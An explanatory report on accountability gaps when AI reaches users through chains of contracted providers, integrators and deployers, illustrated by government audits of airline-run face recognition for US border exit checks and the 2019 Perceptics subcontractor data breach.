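# Accountability gaps when AI capabilities reach users through contracted intermediaries

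## How AI reaches users through a chain of contracts

An AI supply chain is the group of organisations that build, sell, adapt and run an AI system. Few companies have the data, expertise and computing power to train an advanced model, so most that want one rent it. The owner keeps the model on servers it controls and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. The customer builds a product that uses the model and may sell that product to another business, which offers it to the public. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) expected renting to become the main way organisations adopt AI because it takes so little money and effort. Each company has contracts with the companies next to it in the chain, and often with no others. When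 the system harms someone, or a person uses it to do harm, it can be hard to establish which company should have noticed and which is accountable.

### The parties

A retailer might have an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders and refunds. The retailer bought the assistant from a software firm. The software firm rents a language model through a cloud platform, a company that hires out computing power and also sells access to other companies' models. A fourth company trained the model and owns it.

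That fourth company is the model provider. The software firm is the integrator, because it builds the model into a product, and the retailer is the deployer, because it uses that product to serve its own customers, who are the end users. Every contracted company between the model provider and the end users, including the cloud platform, is an intermediary.

| Party | Role | Has a contract with | Controls |
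|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Model provider | Cloud platform | The model and its training |
| Cloud platform | Intermediary | Model provider, software firm | Customer accounts and the connection to the model |
| Software firm | Integrator (and intermediary) | Cloud platform, retailer | The assistant's instructions, data and added filters |
| Retailer | Deployer (and intermediary) | Software firm, shoppers | Where the assistant appears and what it may do for shoppers |
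| Shopper | End user | Retailer | What he or she types |

The shopper both operates the assistant and is affected by its answers. In other systems, the operator and the affected person are different people. For example, when an airline runs face matching for a border agency, airline staff operate the camera and the traveller is the person affected.

One company can hold several roles. A retailer with its own engineers can rent the model directly and be both integrator and deployer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The paper's dataset of publicly reported business ties also contains chains similar to the retailer's. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. IBM rents models from OpenAI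 when a client's application needs a larger one, which puts the client two contracts away from OpenAI.

### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People use the word for almost anything good about an institution, and Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable. A forum can be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement, for example, usually has to leave the penalty to parliament. Bovens requires only that a penalty be possible, because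 otherwise the actor is just supplying information.

Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but his definition of accountability also applies to companies, and he lists contracts among the things that can create the obligation it describes. A model provider does not meet the definition just by publishing a yearly transparency report, because no particular forum gets to question the provider about the contents. The power to cut off a customer is not enough either. Bovens treats control as broader than accountability, because one party can direct another without ever hearing an explanation from it.

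Moral responsibility concerns who caused a harm and could have acted otherwise, while legal liability concerns who must pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate the two, and that focusing only on compensation misses much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility. Suppose the retailer's assistant promises refunds that the retailer does not give. An engineer at the software firm who wrote careless instructions may be responsible, and the retailer may be liable to the shopper. If the retailer settles quietly and nobody asks the software firm what went wrong, the shopper is compensated without anyone having to explain the failure.

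Under Bovens's definition, an accountable chain needs a party that has a duty and faces consequences. The ethics of blame adds two more requirements. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. For a company in a supply chain, ignorance means that it could not see the conduct in question, and compulsion means that it could not have changed it. So for any given harm, a single party should have the duty to prevent it, be able to see and change the conduct that causes it, and face consequences for failing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only where the same party has knowledge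 and control at the same time.

An accountability gap opens when these conditions fall to different parties, so that nobody who has to answer for a harm had the means to notice or prevent it. For example, a fraudster might discover that the retailer's assistant will write convincing phishing emails. The model provider forbids this and could block it, but the requests may arrive mixed in with the software firm's other traffic. The software firm can read the conversations and tighten the instructions, but it may have promised the retailer only a working product. The retailer knows whose account it was but may never open the transcripts. The people who receive the emails have no contract with any of these companies.

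Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse when it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, provided they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, a company is still responsible if it could have found out what was happening but arranged its business so that it would not have to.

### Many hands

This difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, is older than the AI industry. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Two usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame everybody, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each person caused and could have avoided.

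Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, extended the problem of many hands to software, which teams build partly from components written by other teams. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and "ownership without liability", where a vendor keeps its rights in the software but disclaims in the small print any liability for what the software does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

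That last barrier looks different now that companies rent software out. A vendor in the 1990s had little control over its software after shipping it on a disk, whereas a provider that sells through an API runs every request on infrastructure it manages. Cobbe and colleagues observe that such providers reserve the right to change their terms or withdraw the service at will, yet disclaim legal accountability for what happens through it. The provider may not know what its customers are doing with the service, but it can hardly claim to have lost control at the point of sale.

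Bovens suggests that forums can get around the problem of many hands by treating the organisation as a single actor and letting it assign blame internally. This works tolerably well when one company caused the harm. In a supply chain, the same problem arises between companies, which have no common boss to assign blame among them.

In his later essay, Thompson rebuts another excuse available to companies in a chain, that somebody else would have done it if they had refused. A model provider might say this about a questionable customer who would otherwise go to a competitor. But if the excuse clears one provider, it clears all the others too, and then no one is responsible.

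For a study published in 2023, Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers working within these chains. According to Cen and colleagues, the engineers took responsibility for the components they directly controlled, which can leave harms elsewhere in the chain unattended. Because interviews record how people describe their duties, they cannot show how often harms went unnoticed as a result.

### The accountability horizon

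An engineer who did want to look further along the chain would learn little. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see the rest of its chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. In the retailer's chain, the software firm is two steps from the model provider and the retailer is three, so the provider may know about the software firm but not the retailer, where the assistant is used.

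A company also has only partial knowledge of the neighbouring companies it can see in the chain. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer of a model knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how others will use it. The business at the far end of the chain knows exactly what it wants the system for, but may never hear about those failures. Sometimes a supplier withholds the information for commercial reasons. In other cases the supplier hasn't noticed the risk either, or the risk comes from two companies' components working together and appears only once the system is running.

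System prompts, for example, are standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types, and every company in the chain can add its own. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation can see only the prompts it contributed, although the combination shapes the output. If the retailer's assistant starts behaving oddly, the retailer can check its own instructions but has to trust the other companies'.

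Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, express the limits on visibility and control mathematically. They represent the chain as a graph whose nodes are components, such as models and datasets, with an arrow from each component to anything built from it. If the owner of component *v* knows about everything up to *m* steps upstream, interactions between components further back are hidden from the owner. For instance, two sources of training data might overlap and make the finished model overconfident about the material they share.

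Let *h*<sub>v</sub> be the procedure that produces *v* from its inputs. Control is "dispersed" if people up to *m* steps upstream can change their own procedures so that no available substitute for *h*<sub>v</sub> will restore the old behaviour of *v*. An update from the model provider can put the software firm in this position. If the firm cannot restore the old assistant by rewriting its instructions, it still owes the retailer a working product but no longer has the means to deliver it.

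Hopkins and colleagues also showed, with proofs and experiments, that explanations of an AI decision become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider. This complicates any definition of accountability that begins with an obligation to explain.

### Reach and concentration

Cen and colleagues tried to map the real network. They started from 36 large model providers, searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the business ties reported in them. After cleaning, the map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

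Through supply ties alone, Google reaches 1,019 organisations within two steps, Anthropic 924 and OpenAI 852. Two steps is shorter than a full chain, but it is about where the accountability horizon lies. OpenAI has 311 direct supply ties in the same data, including those with its own suppliers, so well over half of the 852 must be customers of its customers.

The ties are also unevenly spread, with the best-connected tenth of companies holding 80 per cent of them overall and about 85 per cent in the parts of the network that deal in models or computing hardware. The model part contains 1,204 companies, but by a standard index it is as concentrated as a market of 28 equal ones.

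These figures count reported relationships, so they are a poor guide to money or volume of use. Because the search began with the big providers, it was bound to find them well connected. Four in five ties rest on a single document, though a hand check of 50 entries found only one error (another four could not be checked because the sources were unavailable). The bigger gap is at the bottom of the chains, since a software firm's contract with a mid-sized retailer seldom makes the news. The chains are probably longer there, and include more companies, than any map based on public documents can show.

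### The case for dividing the work

Organisations routinely buy what others can make better. Hopkins and colleagues find problems in long chains, but they say that dividing work among organisations is not harmful in itself. It lowers costs and lets organisations specialise, and they see it as a sign of healthy growth in the industry.

Similarly, a contract that assigns each duty to whichever company can perform it most cheaply may well protect the shopper better than one company that does everything itself. A model provider can train a model once to refuse requests for phishing emails, on behalf of every customer. If thousands of integrators each had to do this, the cost would be far higher and some of them would do it badly. The retailer, however, knows its own refund policy, which the model provider has no reason to learn.

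The argument is sound if duties fall on the parties that can perform them most easily, but bargaining power can shift them elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues note that large providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, since the customer needs the provider much more than the provider needs any one customer. A small integrator can therefore end up making promises about a model it cannot inspect. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft supports financially, would have regulators allocate responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI.

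*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 27 AI professionals, and concludes that some arrangements of companies and systems make accountability unattainable, however hard the participants try, until the arrangement itself changes. The study gives reasons to think such arrangements exist but does not estimate how common they are. The retailer's chain is not necessarily one of them, since a different contract or a shared log of conversations could give the same party both the ability to see what happens and the duty to act on it.

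Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint overseers whose specific job is to watch how an organisation works and get its faults corrected, though he admits that this adds more hands. The overseers have to be independent and know a great deal about what they oversee. These requirements are hard to meet together because the people who know most tend to depend on the organisation for what they know. An auditor whom the model provider pays and briefs will understand the system but may hesitate to criticise it. A government audit office, with legal powers to ask for records and no stake in the sale, has a better chance of being both independent and well informed.

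## What auditors found when airlines ran face recognition for US border control

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2019 and 2020 it examined a programme in which airlines photograph departing passengers for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its report, *Facial Recognition* (2020), and a follow-up cover the whole chain from the vendor of the matching algorithm to the airline employee at the boarding gate.

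Congress has required a system for recording foreign nationals' arrivals and departures since 1996. Since 2004, the system has had to include biometrics, such as fingerprints or photographs of the face. One aim is to identify people who stay longer than they are allowed to. CBP has long taken fingerprints on arrival, when every passenger has to pass an officer. But about 300,000 people a day leave the country by air, and US airports generally have no secure exit area where officers could inspect them. CBP chose to work through the airlines because their staff already check documents at the gate.

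### From passenger list to boarding gate

CBP does the matching with a cloud service called the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), which it introduced in 2017. Before a flight, the airline sends CBP the passenger manifest, which lists travellers' names, dates of birth and other details. TVS searches government databases for photographs of those people, including ones from passports, visas and earlier border inspections. It converts each photograph into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and collects the templates into a gallery for that flight. The gallery is ready six hours before departure, and TVS updates it if the airline adds passengers.

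At the gate, a camera photographs each passenger and sends the image to TVS over an encrypted connection. TVS makes a template from the photograph and compares it with those in the gallery. The gate agent sees a coloured light indicating a match or no match, but receives no personal information about the passenger. If several attempts fail, the agent compares the passenger's face with the passport by eye. CBP (2025) explains in the regulation that now governs the programme that the airline may call CBP officers when something looks wrong, but does not have to. CBP deletes photographs of US citizens within 12 hours and can keep those of foreign nationals for up to 75 years.

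The model provider is a private vendor that supplies the matching algorithm. CBP is the integrator because it built and runs TVS, which uses the algorithm. The deployer is the airline or airport authority, which chooses and pays for the cameras. The gate agent is the end user, and the traveller is the affected person. CBP officers are not usually at the gate.

The public can learn less about the vendor than about any other party. When commenters on the draft regulation asked about the training data and the models, CBP replied that the information was proprietary. It pointed instead to tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, in which the vendor ranked among the top five in most categories.

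Airlines also benefit from the arrangement. Federal rules already require them to check that each passport belongs to the passenger presenting it, and CBP (2023) announced a voluntary test in which airlines could use TVS to meet that requirement. Some airlines now accept a face match in place of a boarding pass.

### What the partners sign

An airline or airport must sign a statement of requirements before it can use TVS. CBP's *Biometric Air Exit Business Requirements* (2018) is an early version, and version 3.0 dates from 2023. Partners must delete each photograph as soon as they have sent it to TVS. Partners, their vendors and the firms that install their systems may not keep photographs for their own business purposes. Partners must also post CBP-approved signs far enough in front of the camera for travellers to read them and opt out before they reach it, and must let CBP audit their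 compliance.

On paper, then, CBP had both a rule against keeping photographs and a way to find out whether anyone was breaking it.

### Three years before the first audit

GAO's auditors worked from May 2019 to September 2020. They read CBP's plans, test reports and privacy documents, and visited airports in Atlanta, Las Vegas and Orlando, a cruise port in Florida and a land crossing in Arizona. They watched five flights board, called CBP's information line, and interviewed government officials, Delta Air Lines, an airline trade association and four privacy groups. They judged the programme's privacy protections against eight principles that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, adopted in 2008. One principle is that agencies should audit how personal data is used.

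The auditors picked sites for variety, so their observations cannot show how common a problem was across the country. They examined CBP's supervision of the airlines and did not search the airlines' computers for stored photographs.

Airlines had been using TVS since 2017 and cruise lines since 2018. CBP first audited a partner, an airline, in March 2020, by which time the system had verified more than 7 million travellers. It had no plan for auditing the others. Officials had told GAO that the next version of the partner requirements would include audit procedures. CBP issued that version in January 2020 without them, and later explained that it did not want to reissue the document whenever the procedures changed. It intended to send partners the procedures before each audit instead, but had not written any by May 2020. CBP's Privacy Office was reviewing the programme as a whole, but considered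 audits of individual partners to be the programme office's job.

GAO gives inconsistent figures for how many airlines were left. *Facial Recognition* (2020) refers to "more than 20" airline partners in one passage and to over 20 airlines, airports and cruise lines combined in another. The report's web page gives "more than 20" airline partners in one place and 27 in another. The 27 may be a mistake, because CBP had installed the system at 27 airports by then.

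CBP told GAO that audits were a low priority because partners could not access CBP's internal databases and had no incentive to keep photographs for purposes the programme did not authorise. The privacy groups disputed the claim about incentives, suggesting that an airline might, for example, use the photographs for face recognition at its lounge entrances. Airline industry representatives answered that airlines and airports did not want the photographs, because storing them would bring risk and liability.

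The point about databases does not help much, because the airline's own camera takes the photograph before CBP receives anything, and an airline could build up a collection without touching a government system. The point about incentives is more persuasive, and the airlines' fear of liability supports it. But it was a guess about how some twenty companies and their suppliers would behave, and CBP already had the right to check. It also had a warning in 2019, when a subcontractor on another part of the programme copied travellers' photographs to its own network against CBP's rules. By Thompson's standard, CBP could not have pleaded ignorance if an airline had turned out to be keeping pictures, because it had foreseen the possibility clearly enough to write a rule against it.

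### Signs at the gate

Signs are much easier to check than data deletion, because anyone at the gate can see whether one is there. GAO's auditors found no signs at a Las Vegas gate where face recognition had been running for about two months. Local CBP officers had the signs in storage and put them up during the visit. A sign at another gate in the same airport told US citizens that CBP would hold their photographs for up to 14 days, although CBP had more than a year earlier cut the period to 12 hours.

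CBP required airlines to post signs but had not enforced the requirement. The programme office told GAO it was too small to inspect gates and relied on local officers. The local officers said they lacked the staff to check every flight, and no CBP policy required them to. Some airlines that shared gates with a participating airline took the signs down before their own flights, and the participating airline sometimes forgot to put them back.

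CBP officials accepted that the programme was ultimately responsible for informing travellers. This is an accountability gap because CBP had to answer for the signs but had no staff at the gate, and the airline staff who were there faced no penalty for not putting them up.

Travellers needed the signs to learn that they could refuse to be photographed. The signs GAO saw directed those who wanted to refuse to ask an officer or gate agent for "alternative procedures", but did not explain what those were. The privacy groups reported that officers and airline agents had warned people who opted out that they might face extra security checks, wait longer or even be refused boarding. CBP answered that the signs did not need to say more because opting out had no consequences.

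In a study of airport departures in August 2021, CBP put the share of travellers who opted out of face recognition at about 0.28 per cent. The rest may nearly all have been content to be photographed, but they include anyone who did not know there was a choice.

### Accurate matching and missing photographs

In May and June 2019, an independent test unit within CBP measured how the system performed on real flights. GAO compares the results with the minimum standards CBP had set.

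| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers whom TVS matched correctly | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers whom TVS matched to somebody else's photograph | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| In-scope travellers whom the airline photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

In-scope travellers are the foreign nationals from whom the law required biometrics. TVS matched about 98 per cent of the photographs it received of these travellers, but it received no photograph for about a fifth of them. It therefore confirmed the departure of roughly 78 per cent of in-scope travellers on participating flights (0.98 × 0.80).

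The missing fifth was largely due to problems at the gate. The testers saw cameras malfunction during boarding at all three airports they visited, and systems at some gates were configured incorrectly. Gate agents also let certain passengers, including families and people in wheelchairs, skip the camera to save time. GAO's auditors saw agents do the same. On one of the five flights they watched, TVS failed to match about a quarter of the passengers because poor lighting and camera problems had spoiled the photographs.

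The test unit recommended that CBP set standards for airline cameras and investigate why they kept failing. CBP officials said they planned no further action. They expected the rate to improve as staff and travellers got used to the process, and they did not want to dictate which equipment airlines bought. Airlines took part voluntarily, and CBP wanted to stay on good terms with them so it could recruit more.

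DHS's director of test and evaluation found no clear, measurable benefit from the system to airport officers' daily work, which would normally have led him to rate it not operationally effective. Because it made departure records more reliable, he instead created a new category for it, "potential to be operationally effective". An airline that skips the camera removes that benefit too, because CBP then has only the airline's word that the passenger left.

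Five CBP analysts were responsible for monitoring all of this. Each week they reviewed two randomly chosen flights from each airport, and the programme produced reports on match rates. The reviews caught some faults, including a camera system that was sending mirror images of people's faces. But nothing alerted the analysts when performance at a gate dropped below the minimum. CBP learned about the badly lit flight from GAO's auditors, and its staff then found the same problem on other flights from that airport. Officials agreed that automatic alerts would be useful and acknowledged that the system could already produce them.

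CBP also argued that airlines would keep their cameras working to avoid boarding delays. Airlines do care about delays, but an agent with a faulty camera and a long queue can avoid one by checking passports by hand, so the flight leaves on time without the photographs.

Outside checks on the algorithm were better than those on the cameras. In December 2019 NIST published tests of more than 100 face-matching algorithms, many of which performed differently for different demographic groups. A version of the algorithm used in TVS was among the most accurate on many measures. CBP's own analysis found no measurable difference by age, sex or nationality, though CBP has no data on travellers' race and uses nationality as a stand-in. One laboratory test of an algorithm can serve every airport that uses it, but it doesn't cover local conditions such as the lighting at a gate in Las Vegas.

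### What became of the recommendations

GAO made five recommendations and DHS agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed every one.

| Recommendation | Status | What CBP did |
|---|---|---|
| Make privacy notices complete and current | Implemented | Published a list of locations and opt-out instructions, and trained call-centre staff |
| Have signs at every location | Implemented | Surveyed the signs, rewrote them, shipped new ones and adopted written procedures |
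| Plan and carry out audits of partners, contractors and vendors | Implemented | Adopted an audit plan and procedures, and reported ten assessments in three years |
| Plan how to meet the photo capture requirement | Not implemented | Removed the requirement |
| Alert staff when performance falls below thresholds | Implemented | Set up automatic performance reports, with alerts for outages and missing galleries |

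CBP reported one assessment in fiscal year 2020, five in 2021 and four in 2022, which implies six by the end of September 2021, when the 2021 fiscal year closed. *Facial Recognition Technology* (Gambler, 2022), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee in July 2022, reported only five completed and three under way. These counts are hard to reconcile unless CBP was counting differently, for instance by location in one case and by company in the other.

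Gambler also told the subcommittee that CBP should audit its partners at seaports and land crossings, as well as vendors and contractors with access to personal data. In December 2022 CBP sent GAO its audit plan and procedures. It planned four more assessments in the following fiscal year and intended to begin assessing partners at sea no later than fiscal year 2024. On that basis GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The decision is defensible, because GAO had asked CBP to develop and carry out a plan, and CBP was now doing so. But a reader who sees only the word "implemented" could think CBP had audited all its partners, when it had not yet started on the cruise lines.

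The photo capture recommendation ended differently, with DHS approving a new requirements document in November 2022 that dropped the 97 per cent target. CBP had set the target in 2017, when it thought it might own and run the gate cameras. After the airlines took over the cameras, CBP kept the target but no longer controlled whether anyone met it. It eventually told GAO that it could not require airlines to photograph every traveller, partly because it did not have enough staff to be at every gate.

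The government's inability to compel the airlines was at least partly a choice. DHS proposed in 2008 to make airlines collect biometrics from departing foreigners but later withdrew the proposal, and in 2020 CBP officials told GAO they had no plans to require airlines to use face recognition. There were reasonable arguments for leaving it voluntary, including the cost to airlines. But withdrawing the proposal did nothing about the travellers who were boarding without being photographed, and it left CBP with no minimum standard for judging the airlines' performance.

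The new monitoring was a clearer improvement. CBP now sends automatic reports to the airlines as well as to its own staff, so both can see when match rates fall. It also still samples two flights per airport each week.

### The rule in force since December 2025

The programme kept growing while GAO followed up its recommendations. By July 2022 CBP had tried face recognition for departures at 32 airports and was still using it at 26 of them. A regulation from CBP (2025), in force since 26 December 2025, removes the limit of 15 airports and seaports for departure pilots. It allows DHS to photograph any foreign national entering or leaving the country, and ends the exemptions for children under 14, people over 79 and holders of certain visas. US citizens can still ask for a manual check.

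Airlines still have no corresponding duty to take the photographs, and those that choose to take them continue to pay for the cameras. CBP may send its own officers to run face recognition at the gates of airlines that do not participate. The regulation allows gate agents to use their discretion with families and disabled travellers, a practice listed in the 2019 test among the causes of missing photographs. CBP admits that it has still not reached 97 per cent coverage of departures, which it once expected to achieve by 2024.

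The requirements for partners are largely unchanged. Partners must delete the photographs at once, not keep them for business purposes, and accept audits. CBP says it bears "the ultimate responsibility" for collecting biometrics. It acknowledges that some places may not have had adequate signs and now checks signs periodically, but points out that it does not manage airport departure areas. Some commenters asked DHS to use a law that limits liability for anti-terrorism technology to protect participating airlines from legal claims over discrimination and privacy breaches. DHS declined to give blanket protection and told airlines to seek certification for their devices together with their technology suppliers.

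In an assessment, CBP staff interview the partner's IT department, scan the systems that process photographs, and try to break into them. CBP reports that by January 2024, nearly two years before the regulation took effect, it had completed 14 assessments and had not found any partner keeping photographs in breach of the requirements. That total equals the ten assessments it reported up to fiscal year 2022 plus the four it had planned for 2023, which suggests that CBP was keeping to its plan at that point.

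This is the best available evidence that the airlines were telling the truth when they said they did not want the photographs, but it is CBP's own summary of its own checks. Officials had told GAO that partners would get the rules before each audit, so an airline that was keeping photographs would have had warning and time to delete them. Judging the work would require reading the audit reports. Nash, in *CBP audit of airlines' data privacy practices*, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and CBP replied that it had no responsive documents. That reply does not show that there were no audits, because the request described audits that airlines had to complete, covering compliance with GAO's policies, and CBP's assessments do not fit that description.

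A gate sign that CBP (2026) was using in May 2026 tells travellers, without any of these qualifications, that "Carriers immediately delete any photos taken during this process". CBP bases this statement on the airlines' signed commitments and the assessments it has carried out.

### How far the comparison with an API goes

For an airline, using TVS is a lot like renting an AI model, because the airline gets results without holding the algorithm. In *Interview with US Customs and Border Protection*, published by SITA, which sells technology to airlines and airports, CBP calls TVS "identity-as-a-service". The parties correspond roughly as follows.

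| At the boarding gate | When a company rents a language model |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the matching algorithm | Company that trained the model |
| CBP, which runs TVS | Model provider or cloud platform that runs the API |
| Airline or airport authority | Integrator and deployer |
| Gate agent | End user |
| Traveller | Person affected by the output |

CBP and AI model providers both set conditions for using their services but are absent when people use them. CBP gave airlines sensible duties and reserved the right to audit them, but didn't use that right for about three years because it trusted the airlines' incentives and had other work to do. A model provider with a similar clause in its contracts could easily do the same. Both may also know how accurate their algorithm is in tests without knowing how well the finished system works for a customer.

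The comparison is weaker when it comes to what can go wrong. TVS only checks whether a face matches someone CBP already expects on a particular flight. An airline cannot use it to identify a stranger in the street, because the stranger's template is not in the gallery, and a gate agent can do little with a match except let the passenger board. The main danger from the airline is that it keeps the photographs. A general language model, by contrast, will produce text or computer code in response to almost any request, and the main danger is what people do with it, such as using a retailer's shopping assistant to write phishing emails.

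If an airline secretly keeps photographs, they sit on the airline's computers and leave no trace in TVS, so CBP has to inspect the airline to find them. A request for phishing emails, however, has to pass through the computers that run the model, so the company operating them may be able to notice it without an inspection, provided its arrangement with the customer lets it examine the traffic. CBP's years without audits are therefore weak evidence that a model provider would be equally unaware of misuse.

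It is harder, however, for an auditor to judge whether a language model has been misused. An airline that stores a photograph plainly breaches CBP's requirements, but an email asking bank customers to confirm their details may read the same whether it comes from the bank or a criminal.

CBP was also in an unusually weak bargaining position. It needed airlines to volunteer to help it fulfil a legal mandate, so it was reluctant even to specify which cameras they should buy. Large model providers often have more bargaining power and offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Such a provider could probably enforce an audit clause that CBP would have hesitated to press, though it might also hesitate if it feared losing a large customer.

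CBP had the advantage of knowing who its partners were. Most were large companies it already regulated, and there were few enough to visit. A model provider may have thousands of direct customers, and more companies beyond its accountability horizon. Inspections like CBP's would be practical for only a small share of them, so a provider would have to rely much more on what it can see from its own computers.

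Finally, CBP had to answer to GAO, which was outside the arrangement between CBP and the airlines. GAO could read CBP's internal documents, send people to watch passengers board, and follow up on its recommendations for more than two years. Neither CBP nor the airlines had publicly reported the missing audits before GAO asked about them. A contract between a model provider and an integrator does not, by itself, give any outside body the right to make such inquiries.

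## Other government audits of contracted face recognition and identity checks

CBP's assessments found no airline keeping passengers' photographs. But at a land crossing in Texas, a subcontractor on a related CBP pilot copied travellers' pictures to its own network, where a hacker obtained them. DHS's inspector general investigated that breach. GAO has audited how federal investigators use other organisations' face recognition and how the tax agency uses a private company to verify people's identities. In most of these cases, unlike at the airport gate, a government agency is the customer and relies on technology that another organisation runs.

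### The Perceptics breach

In 2018 CBP began testing whether cameras at the Anzalduas crossing could photograph people in moving cars well enough for TVS to match them. The fullest account is *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the DHS Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog. CBP hired Unisys, an IT company, to design and install the system. Unisys hired Perceptics to install its image-capture technology and maintain the equipment. Perceptics had already supplied CBP with licence plate readers, also as a subcontractor.

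The inspector found that CBP's security and privacy clauses had passed correctly to Unisys and then to Perceptics through flow-down clauses, which oblige a company to impose its own duties on its subcontractors. Contractors could keep sensitive data only on approved, encrypted devices. They had to report any known or suspected incident involving such data to the department's security staff within one hour of discovering it. Perceptics employees had completed the required training and signed rules of behaviour.

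Perceptics staff visited the site at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019 for maintenance that CBP and Unisys had approved, such as replacing camera lenses. During these visits they also connected an unencrypted USB drive to the computer that held the pictures and copied about 184,000 images, or about 100,000 by CBP's count after removing duplicates. They later loaded the images onto a company server. None of the work orders allowed this. Unisys's investigation found that Perceptics had taken the images to improve performance.

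On 13 May 2019 Perceptics received an email demanding 20 bitcoin within 72 hours. It did not pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. CBP told GAO's airport auditors that it had found no images from the pilot there, but the inspector reported that CBP had found at least 19. Either CBP's statement to GAO was wrong, or CBP found the images soon afterwards.

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Perceptics told the FBI about the ransom email the same day and told Unisys four days later. Unisys did not tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article on 24 May, 11 days after the email. The lawyers note that both companies seem to have promptly begun checking whether they had lost sensitive data, and advise contractors to send a preliminary report instead of waiting for the answer. The one-hour rule covered suspected incidents so that nobody would wait. But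 CBP had no other source of information about Perceptics' network, so the rule worked only if one of the two companies chose to obey it.

CBP rejected the finding that it had not adequately protected the pictures. The USB port was inside a locked enclosure, which Perceptics was allowed to open only for maintenance. Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020) reported that CBP's chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, blamed a subcontractor who "disregarded the terms of their contract and normal ethical business principles".

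The inspector replied that the data had still left the site. Extra technical controls could have prevented the copying, and CBP was responsible for securing the system even though the subcontractor had supplied the equipment. Moak was right about who broke the rules, but the inspector's argument about prevention is stronger. CBP disabled the USB ports soon after the breach, so it could have done so earlier. Encrypting similar equipment took longer, about four months.

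CBP had also worked with Perceptics before this pilot, under a contract in 2008–2010 and in another pilot in 2016. CBP's investigators found more than 105,000 licence plate images from that earlier work on the company's servers. Perceptics had obtained the images with permission but had kept them beyond the one-year limit. If CBP had checked whether Perceptics had deleted them, it would have learned before this pilot began that the company did not follow CBP's data rules.

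After the breach, CBP made Unisys end its contract with Perceptics. It also suspended Perceptics from federal contracts in June 2019, but lifted the suspension that September after the company signed a compliance agreement. The inspector found that Unisys had broken the reporting rule too, but mentioned no penalty. The inspector did not interview or request information from either company, so most of what is known about their conduct comes from CBP's records and Unisys's own investigation.

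CBP asked all its IT contractors to sign statements guaranteeing compliance with their contracts. Perceptics had already signed such promises, so another signature would probably not have stopped it. More usefully, CBP's security staff set out to examine vendors' hard drives to verify that they stored no images. They inspected equipment at four airports and a test laboratory. At the three sites they examined most closely, they found no traveller biometrics on the devices, but they found security weaknesses at the airports.

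The inspector recommended that CBP carry out all the fixes its staff had identified, extend them to every pilot site and routinely assess partners' equipment. CBP agreed and asked the inspector to close all three recommendations as implemented. In September 2020 the inspector left them open, partly because CBP's plan for assessing equipment did not appear to be specific to the biometric programme.

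### Outside face recognition in criminal investigations

An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect can ask another organisation to search its photographs for a match. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) examined how the FBI did this through FACE Services, a unit of 29 specialists. The unit searched the FBI's own database and, on an agent's request, those of the State and Defense departments and 16 states. All the state databases included driver's licence photographs. Each partner's own face recognition system produced possible matches, which an FBI specialist reviewed before sending the agent the best one or two as leads. Federal agencies have also used commercial services, such as Clearview AI, that can search billions of photographs.

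Unlike a TVS check at the gate, a search for a suspect can cover millions of people who are not under suspicion, and a false match may lead investigators to pursue one of them.

The FBI's written agreements with its partners covered legal authority, privacy and security, but set no standard for accuracy. The FBI did set one for its own system, which had to include a photograph of the person in its results at least 85 per cent of the time when the database contained one.

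Between August 2011 and December 2015, FBI agents requested almost 215,000 searches of partners' databases, about 36,000 of which included driver's licence photographs. The FBI had not assessed the accuracy of any partner's system. Officials in Michigan and Texas told GAO that the FBI had never asked about theirs.

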